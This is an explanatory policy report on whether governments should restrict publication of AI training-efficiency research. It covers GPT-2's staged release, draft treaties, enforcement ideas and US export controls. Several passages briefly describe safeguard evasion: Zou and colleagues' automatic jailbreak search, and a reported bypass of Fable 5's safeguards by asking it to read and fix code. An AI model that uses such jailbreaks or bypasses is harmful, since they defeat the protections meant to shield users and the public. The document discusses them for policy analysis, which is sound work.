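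One episode in *AI 2040* shows why the choice would be hard. A company comes close to building an AI that keeps learning on the job, and because of the transparency rules, experts around the world quickly notice and debate the danger in public. But *AI 2040* also calls the breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert project. Even someone who favours openness in general has a reason to delay publication of an unusually large advance, since publication cannot be undone and a government that waits can still publish later.

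### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether to publish a method also depends on what the method does. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give a framework for this decision in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which they wrote partly because AI researchers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security. In that field, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the vendor can then write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research may not work this way, because many of the weaknesses it exposes are in society and are much harder to patch.

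They compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Defenders gain more if publication brings more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

The table applies these factors to the fourfold better training method from the first section and to a real attack method. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automatic way to find "jailbreaks", pieces of text that make a model ignore its safety training. Many of the jailbreaks they developed on open-weight models also worked on private ones such as ChatGPT. They told the companies before publishing.

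| Factor | Fourfold better training method | Automatic jailbreak search |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Large rivals probably would, but a small group might take years | Probably, because the search needs little compute |
| Can attackers use it? | Only with enough chips and engineering skill | Yes, and some only have to copy a line of text |
| Does publication attract people to work on a defence? | Not much, because the method has no flaw to repair | Yes |
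| Does a good defence exist? | Only against particular things that cheaper models could do | Partly, because companies can block known texts but a new search may find others |
| Is the defence cheap to spread? | No, vaccines and safer power grids take years | Yes for models on a company's own servers, but no for copies of open weights |

For the jailbreak, the framework favours warning the companies first and publishing later, as Zou and colleagues did. It is less favourable to publishing the training method, because the details might help a small group with some chips a great deal. A defender would learn little from them except how far a regulator should lower its compute thresholds, and a confidential report could provide that.

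This doesn't settle whether to restrict the method, because Shevlane and Dafoe consider only misuse and leave out the wider benefits of research. For a general training method, those benefits include nearly everything people do with AI. Their framework also doesn't weight the five factors. It is therefore most useful for comparing two papers, or for choosing between immediate and delayed release. Deciding on a general ban requires an estimate of what everyone else would lose.

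### Universities, poorer users and other countries

Suppose a university department has 64 H100s. With free publication, the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, and with a ban it falls only twofold. After three years, the department would need eight times as many chips under the ban, or 512, to do the work that 64 could do in the same time without it.

The same calculation applies to a criminal group with 64 chips, and this is the central difficulty with a general ban. A ban works by making AI development more expensive for everyone who depends on published methods, and that group includes far more universities, hospitals and small companies than terrorists. Governments could license trusted institutions to receive restricted papers, but large universities in rich countries would probably get licences most easily, and leaks would become more likely as more people received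 the papers.

People who only use AI would lose less than people who build it. Users can benefit from a method without reading about it, because competition pushes companies to pass savings on to customers even if they keep their methods secret. But much of that competition comes from open-weight developers who build on published work, so prices would fall more slowly if a ban weakened them. This would matter most to users in poorer countries and to anyone who needs to run a model on their own cheap hardware.

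The leading companies would lose the least from a ban on publication. They could still use everything they discover, while their competitors would lose the outside research that helps them catch up, as it helped DeepSeek. A government could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to share restricted methods with licensed rivals or by limiting the research itself, but both measures go well beyond a ban on publication.

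If only one country imposed the ban, some researchers would move abroad. Researchers can move much faster than data centres, so a rule on papers is easier to escape than a rule on chips. Even the commenter who wanted criminal penalties conceded that American secrecy aimed at foreign powers would encourage them to invest more in AI research. The country with the ban would then lose researchers and the benefits of openness, while small groups could still read similar work published abroad. An international agreement would avoid most of this loss. Without one, a national ban makes sense mainly for methods that researchers elsewhere are unlikely to find or publish soon.

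### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to withhold an AI system from the public is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 and warned that people could use it to produce fake news, spam and false identities online. It published a paper describing the model and released a small version with 124 million weights, but withheld the full model with 1.5 billion weights, the training code and the training data.

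OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August. On 20 August it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-sized copy, and a student in Munich who had planned to do so changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released their own model of 1.5 billion weights, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

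The delay gave outside researchers some time to study the risks. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. This suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but did not think this was accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by then.

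This outcome is weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated, though people often cite it as proof. Nine months is a short time, and misuse of generated text can be hard to detect. GPT-2's writing was also poor by current standards, so its harmlessness shows little about more capable models. The case also doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

GPT-2 is an even less direct test of publication restrictions, because OpenAI withheld the weights but published the method. The paper explained the model's design and how OpenAI had chosen its training data, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. The AI Futures Project now proposes publishing methods and withholding weights on a larger scale. After six months OpenAI was still withholding the full model's weights, but by then two graduates had trained and released a substitute. Such a policy therefore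 works only when outsiders cannot get enough compute to train the model themselves. The project's plan relies on chip controls to ensure this.

Withholding the paper too would probably have slowed other groups' efforts to copy GPT-2 only a little. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had described in 2018, and both used the transformer, which was already public. Voluntary restraint can hold for a while, as it did when several groups kept their copies private, but one group with different views was enough to end it.

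### If the chips keep multiplying

A restriction could also make things worse when it ends. If it held back algorithms for ten years while factories kept producing chips, and the rules then collapsed, developers could apply a decade of better methods to far more hardware than they would have had when those methods would otherwise have appeared.

Davidson makes this argument against the AI Futures Project's plan, and compares the extra chips to dry tinder. The plan pauses most software progress in about 2030, when AI systems are close to doing AI research without human help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* explains why progress might be very fast after that point. Better software can improve AI on existing chips, without the wait for factories to build new ones. More chips would let more AI systems do research at once and run more experiments.

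Davidson calculates from the project's figures that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes this acceleration *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = s^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

Davidson uses 5 for *s*. A list of research questions in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a best guess of 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. For an acceleration that would last a year with 2030 hardware, the table shows how long it would take in each case.

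| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | If the rules collapse in 2033 | If they collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 should not be taken literally, because they extend a rough estimate across a 10,000-fold change in compute. Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and even 30 days would leave governments very little time to react.

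The plan would also build up a stock of forbidden methods. Companies would publish their discoveries, and the treaty members would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the treaty could then use all the forbidden methods at once. Total research transparency would make this easier by giving every potential violator a list of them.

The objection holds only under certain conditions:

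- Chips continue to accumulate during the restriction.
- The rules end suddenly, or a large developer secretly breaks them. A gradual relaxation would release the stored progress slowly.
- The restriction has held back the developers who own most of the chips.
- Those developers can catch up quickly. If they first have to learn from a series of intermediate models, progress might simply resume at its old rate.

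A ban on publication alone probably does not meet the third condition. The leading companies would keep using their own discoveries, so they would have much less stored progress to release. The objection is more serious for a treaty that limits the use of new algorithms while allowing chip production to grow.

A publication ban does hold small groups back, however. Suppose the compute requirement falls fourfold a year at the leading companies but, because of a ban, only twofold a year for small groups. After five years, the companies need about 1,000 times less compute than at the start, and small groups need 32 times less. If the ban then collapsed and all the methods came out, the small groups' requirement could fall by another factor of 32 within months. They would be no further ahead than if the ban had never existed, but a government that had counted on five more years to prepare its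 defences would suddenly lose them.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. If this goes badly, governments can add chips later, whereas they would struggle to destroy data centres that had become very valuable. A drawback of slow software progress is that new algorithms would leak to covert projects much more easily than chips would. He suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware. He also accepts that adding chips may be the safer way to improve AI, because large models can reason in readable text, while smaller ones might need neuralese, which humans can't read. He is unsure which approach is better overall.

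Some commenters would go further and dismantle the chip factories, so that if a treaty failed, the world would have little hardware for a race. One of them guesses that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the scenario's writers replied that this might be at least as good as the project's own plan, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could become a major power in a world without them.

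## What a ban would cover and how it could be enforced

The costs and benefits of a ban depend on which research it covers. The most detailed proposals are two draft treaties by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has narrower research rules. Both are meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, so they ban some research outright and treat publishing it as one of several ways of taking part.

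### The limits on training

The main numbers are the same in both drafts. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly three times the 10²⁴ limit.

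Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week. That assumes the chips run at full speed. At the 25% utilisation used earlier, it would take about a month. The cluster limit is a judgement about what is safe and practical, and it has already changed. Scher put it at eight H100s in a talk three months before the draft appeared, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025).

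### Two versions of Article VIII

Article VIII of the book's draft lists five kinds of "Restricted Research":

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- distributed or decentralised training methods, and methods designed for consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
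- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

The ban would cover improvements of any size, including a method that made training 1% cheaper. The methods covered include model designs, optimisers, reinforcement learning, and ways of selecting or generating data. Anything that leaves a model's weights unchanged, such as a better way to word a question, is excluded.

Scher and colleagues would restrict improvements in training only if they apply to general-purpose systems and either "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed. Their draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

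Neither "significantly" nor "dramatically" has a numerical threshold, and any threshold would permit smaller savings that multiply into large ones. Six methods that each reduce compute 1.2-fold, a gain Amodei says frontier companies often find, together reduce it about threefold. Scher and colleagues take threefold as the historical yearly rate and give it as their first reason for restricting research. Read literally, their article could allow the trend they want to stop. In their commentary, they go further and call for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

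An earlier draft treaty, from 2023, defines "algorithmic improvement" most broadly, as any advance in technique that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. But none of its articles restricts such improvements. Instead, states would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and review the cap every year as methods improved.

### Controlled and Banned research

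Both of the later drafts divide Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. States would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available to an international body called the Research Controls division, and they would have to prevent Banned research. The division would decide which class each kind of research belongs to, and neither draft gives examples. The book's draft could be fairly mild in practice if the division put most small improvements in the Controlled class.

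The clause on publication applies only to Banned research. States may not assist, encourage or share this research, and prohibited assistance includes funding, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long to stop anyone from evading the ban by splitting a project between countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

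Neither draft has a rule about publishing Controlled research. This is a serious gap, because a state might want its companies to study a training method that is four times better without telling the rest of the world. The division could perhaps require secrecy as a condition of approval, but neither draft limits that power.

The rule on teaching is also unclear. Both drafts restrict improvements, so a lecturer could probably still explain the transformer. But neither draft gives a date that separates existing methods from new ones, so a university would not know whether it could teach a method published a month before the treaty took effect.

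### Six hard cases

The table shows whether six kinds of research would count as Restricted under the two articles. It doesn't distinguish Controlled from Banned research because the drafts leave that choice to the division.

| Research | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A faster attention routine | Restricted if it speeds up training, unclear if it only speeds up finished models | Probably allowed, unless the saving is "dramatic" |
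| Low-precision training | Restricted | Probably allowed, unless the saving is "dramatic" |
| Training spread over distant computers | Restricted | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or if its purpose is to evade the limits |
| A reinforcement-learning method | Restricted if it improves capability or efficiency | Restricted if it brings large gains in general-purpose models |
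| An interpretability result that also saves compute | Restricted if it improves a training method | Allowed unless the gain is large |
| A general optimisation theorem | Unclear | Probably allowed, at least until someone applies it |

FlashAttention is a faster routine for attention, the step in which a model compares each word with others in the text. It saves chip-hours without reducing the number of operations the model needs. The term "computational resources" in Scher and colleagues' article could mean either chip-hours or operations. A faster routine would not bring a large training run under the 10²⁴ limit, which counts operations, but it would help a hidden cluster. If it doubled utilisation from 25% to 50%, 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in four years instead of eight.

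Low-precision training represents each number with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which lets chips work faster. For a training run, both drafts count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so 10²⁴ 8-bit operations still count as 10²⁴. The cluster limit leaves a loophole because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 that works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic still counts as one H100, so sixteen of them could do twice as many operations a second as they would in 16-bit and remain unmonitored.

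Distributed training has its own category because it could defeat the monitoring system. In his talk, Scher describes slowing the connections between groups of chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. In ordinary large-scale training, each group processes different data, and the groups exchange updates to the weights at every step. This needs fast connections, whereas running a finished model needs very little communication between groups. If a method trained well over slow connections, slowing them would no longer prevent training. Chips in different cities would still legally count as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would have to find them all.

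The book's wording covers far more than this. Almost all large training runs are distributed over many chips, and hospitals can use decentralised training to build a shared model without pooling patients' records. Scher and colleagues' wording would probably exempt the hospitals, but somebody would first have to judge whether the hospitals' method could also help build superintelligence.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because people often discover only later how general a method is. OpenAI published PPO in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games, and companies later used it to train chatbots. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the original paper might have passed as research on robots and games. A regulator could test each new method on an unrelated task and restrict it if it worked, but this rule would also restrict many harmless methods.

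Suppose an interpretability researcher studying how a model does arithmetic finds that a third of its weights do nothing, so developers could train a smaller model. She cannot publish the explanation without revealing that a smaller model would suffice. Neither draft has an exception for safety research. Under the book's draft, states could fund interpretability research through the same agency that might ban the results.

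The optimisation theorem is the hardest to classify. The book's definition includes optimisers among training methods, but a proof that some kind of search finishes faster is mathematics, and engineers might use it to plan deliveries or design bridges. If an AI company turned it into a training method a year later, it would be unclear under either draft whether publishing the theorem had been illegal. Both drafts would require states to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but this helps only if the mathematician realises she has made one.

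### Milder instruments

Governments could restrict publication without adopting either treaty. The mildest option is voluntary review, in which a researcher shows a paper to a panel before releasing it but can ignore its advice. This works only with people willing to be persuaded, like the student in Munich who decided not to release his copy of GPT-2.

Delaying publication is slightly more severe. If every paper on training efficiency appeared six months late, a small group that relied on those papers would stay six months behind where it would otherwise have been, but its compute requirement would still fall just as fast. To slow that decline, a government would have to keep lengthening the delay or withhold some methods permanently.

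With redaction, the researcher publishes the results but leaves out the code or the details that others need to reproduce them. Outsiders would learn that training now needs less compute, which regulators need to know, but they could not check the claim properly. Redaction would work best for complicated methods, because when the central idea fits in a sentence, a redacted paper either reveals it or contains little of use.

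A government could instead allow only vetted readers to see the full paper, an approach also used in biology. This would preserve more of the scientific benefit, but if each of 1,000 readers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the paper, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them leaked it.

Funders could discourage the research itself by refusing to pay for work on training efficiency, or they could require review before publication. In his talk, Scher cites the 2014 US pause on funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He stresses that the pause stopped government money but did not make the research illegal. A similar rule for AI would affect universities much more than companies that pay for their own research. Even so, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting publication and funding,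 because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Prohibition, the most severe option, would also bind people who need no public money and ignore advice.

Any compulsory rule short of a complete ban requires someone to decide which papers it covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes two ways of doing this for organisations whose permitted work is close to forbidden work. They could register their research plans before starting, or submit their results for review before publishing. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would also make it harder to claim ignorance later. But a project's results are difficult to predict. Review before publication avoids that problem, though by then several people already know about the discovery. Requiring review would also change how computer scientists work, since many develop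 code in public repositories where anyone can follow each change.

### Who would decide, and how appeals could work

Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the Research Controls division would belong to a new International Superintelligence Agency and include a representative from every member state. The agency's head could change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it by majority vote. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

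Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This makes sense if the main aim is to get those two countries to agree, but it would also let them decide what a mathematician in Brazil may publish. Under the emergency power in both drafts, a paper could become illegal between submission and publication.

Researchers could ask the division to clarify or change a boundary, but neither draft gives them a right to appeal if the division refuses. Only states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another state's complaint and five days to explain itself.

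A country that joined such a treaty could set up its own appeals process. Reviewers would have to give written reasons for refusing a paper, and the author could appeal first to independent specialists with security clearance and then to a court sitting in private. If the specialists missed a deadline, the author could publish. The book's draft treaty has a similar rule for training runs, which count as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes.

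Independent specialists would be hard to find, because many of the people best able to judge a new training method work for companies that could profit from it. The author could not ask colleagues for support without showing them the paper. A national court could not change an international classification, so the government would have to take the author's case to the council.

### Interviews, job records and auditors

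Article IX of both drafts covers enforcement. Each state would have an agency that keeps in contact with researchers whose work is near the boundary of what is banned, explains the rules to them and imposes penalties. Other states would want proof that this was happening, so international inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and station auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. The book's draft would also let inspectors track researchers' whereabouts.

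The small size of the field makes a ban more practical to enforce. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. After allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and they think only a few hundred of these are critical to frontier development. Their broader estimate, which covers people who attend the leading AI conferences, is about 70,000.

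If one interviewer can see 400 people a year, 175 interviewers could see all 70,000. Judging who is telling the truth would be harder. Suppose 50 of the 70,000 are breaking the rules, and interviewers detect nine in ten of them but also wrongly suspect one in ten of everyone else. They would suspect 45 violators and about 7,000 innocent people. Interviews could therefore guide further investigation, but they could not justify punishing anyone. Scher includes lie detectors among 28 possible verification methods but notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. He also warns that governments could use some of the 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

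Inspectors would learn more from organisations that declare themselves. Scher suggests an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the system.

Scher and colleagues also propose a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only those techniques, and inspectors would check the code before the run started. A group that secretly discovered a new technique could then not use it on a large monitored cluster. This is one of the most useful measures in either draft because it works even if nobody finds the group, but it would not stop the group from training on its own hidden chips.

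### The difficulty of finding a small group

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They accept that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice, especially if they pursued an entirely different approach to AI. Scher considers a cluster of about eight H100s small enough to be effectively undetectable, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied required no more hardware than that. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

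According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification will probably be much easier if a treaty covers only the most capable AI systems. This fits Toner's view that chip controls are better suited to targeting frontier AI than to targeting a fixed level of capability.

A ban could still work fairly well without detecting everyone who broke it, since many people would stop because the research had become illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. The compute requirement now falls threefold in a year. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same fall would take 10 to 100 years. Progress would probably slow less, because many teams now duplicate each other's work. If it were proportional to the square root of effort, the fall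 would take roughly three to ten years.

These estimates are based on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Lists of researchers would then be much less useful. Inspectors would need to know what AI models were working on, which is hard because running a model takes relatively few chips. One of his suggestions is to stop anyone from building models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This would not affect capable models that people had already downloaded.

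A ban on publication is easier to police than a ban on research, because anyone who wants to share a method widely has to put it where strangers, including the authorities, can find it. But once a method has been published and copied, it can't be recalled, so the threat of punishment has to deter authors from publishing in the first place. That threat would be weak against someone who posts anonymously or lives in a country outside the treaty.

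## Export controls, secrecy law and the protection of published research

A government that wanted to restrict papers on AI algorithms would probably start with existing laws. In the United States, the obvious one is export control, which the Commerce Department uses to keep advanced chips from China. But export law treats published ideas very differently from chips, and the government has rarely tried to suppress unclassified research by other means.

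### How US export controls treat knowledge

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a company exports technology when it sends a design abroad or reveals it to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation or by showing it on a screen. Revealing it inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

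The regulations cover many items that are not on the Commerce Department's control list, but companies can send most of these to most countries without a licence. The list covers technology for making advanced AI chips but has no general entry for methods of training AI models. The government often relaxes the deemed-export rule even for listed technologies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule because of its effect on American businesses.

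The regulations stop applying to information once it is published. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts information as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also counts manuscripts and algorithms that an author sends to reviewers or foreign co-authors, if the author intends to make them public once a journal or conference accepts them.

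The next section of the regulations, 734.8, excludes the results of "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Teaching in a university's catalogue courses is also outside the regulations. BIS applies the exclusion even to joint fundamental research with organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that face special licensing rules.

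These exclusions reflect a policy that President Reagan set in 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The directive nevertheless said that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that when national security required control, the government should classify the work. It left statutory restrictions in place. The directive is a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it.

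Suppose the researcher with the fourfold better training method works at an American university. Without a licence, she can discuss it with a Chinese doctoral student, send the draft to a co-author in Beijing, and post the paper and its code online. If she instead works at a company that keeps the method secret, the method falls under the regulations, and the Commerce Department could require a licence before she explains it to a foreign colleague.

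Milder restrictions on publication could therefore remove the exclusion for fundamental research. If a university agreed to show its papers only to vetted readers, its research would no longer count as fundamental, and conversations with foreign students in the laboratory could become deemed exports. The regulations allow a short delay to protect a patent, and a check that a paper doesn't reveal a sponsor's confidential information. A researcher who voluntarily submits a paper to government review also keeps the exclusion if she releases the work in line with the review. But the permitted delays don't include a six-month embargo for competitive reasons, like the one at Google DeepMind.

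Publishing something generally frees it from export control, with two exceptions. One covers certain encryption software, and the other covers files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Commerce could add a third exception for training code, because BIS notes that Part 734 sets out how far Commerce has used its legal powers, not how far those powers extend. But both existing exceptions cover electronic files that do something when a machine runs them. A written explanation of the same encryption method can be exported freely, and so can a printed book containing the code.

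### Chips under control and papers outside it

The difference between chips and papers matters more as Commerce tightens its rules on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides remote computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China and about twenty other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* equates this to about 750 H100s.

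Under the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would need about 20 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. With the method that needs a quarter of the compute, they could train an equally capable model in about five months. A Chinese company just below the threshold could therefore gain as much from one public paper as from renting another 2,250 chips, but Commerce would require a licence only for the chips.

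Holland & Knight's list of the rule's significant changes covers chips, data centres and model weights, and none of these changes affects the exclusions for published information or fundamental research. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2 December 2026) likewise describes the new regime as requiring licences for hardware and remote access to it.

The European Union has similar but narrower exclusions. Its 2021 dual-use regulation exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", meaning work not mainly directed towards a practical aim. A paper on cheaper training has a practical aim, so it would have to qualify under the public-domain exemption. That exemption covers information that is already available but does not expressly cover manuscripts awaiting publication, which is why the Netherlands could demand an export licence for influenza research. This gap is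 currently mostly theoretical for AI because the EU's control list does not cover general training methods.

China controls the export of some algorithms. In August 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to its catalogue of restricted exports, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to transfer the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos. The rules are aimed at transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so they give the government a veto over commercial deals more than over scientific papers. They didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing its methods.

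### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States has also tried to control trained models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the government was worried about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

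The rule covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that it exempted all published weights and did not necessarily cover other parts of a model's code, such as its architecture. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open one. If somebody had released an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, companies could have exported closed models trained with less than that without a licence. A developer abroad could therefore have raised the rule's threshold by releasing a large enough open model.

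The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, like other fixed compute thresholds, would have lost force as algorithms improved. Nobody learned how well it worked, because BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, and companies remain free to publish weights. Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

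### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration went further than the rule it had declined to enforce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It covered Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

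Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

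Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* examines the two legal powers cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

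Mondaq's analysis finds both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, or used the military-intelligence power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Under the letter, using a model over the internet also counted as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS might not already have it.

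On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected "trusted partners". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter, which expressly exempted those partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the deemed-export requirement. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was publicly available again from 1 July, while Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

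Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive. But Commerce dropped the controls after 18 days, which left its legal theory largely untested. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

### What the directive means for papers

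The directive does not let Commerce stop AI papers. The military-intelligence power applies to items subject to the regulations, which do not cover published information or fundamental research that its authors intend to publish.

Secret company methods are more exposed to export controls than published research is. Commerce could use the same kind of letter to tell a company that it needs a licence before sharing a training method with any foreign person. Under the wording of 734.7, though, the company could apparently still put the method on a public website, and the regulations would then no longer cover it. The licence requirement would therefore do little to restrict publication. To change that, Commerce would have to add another exception to the definition of "published", which authors would almost certainly challenge in court.

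Informal pressure may matter more than the regulations. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days to review advanced models before release. Mondaq reports that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but questions how voluntary the review can be when the Commerce Department can switch off a company's products by letter. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the resulting framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not made it public. A company under this pressure might also hold back a paper if an official asked it to. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. But coercion is hard to prove, and a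 company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to bring a case.

### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

American law restricts some ideas, mainly about nuclear weapons, from the moment somebody has them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, covers all information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. The Act makes no exception for people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret".

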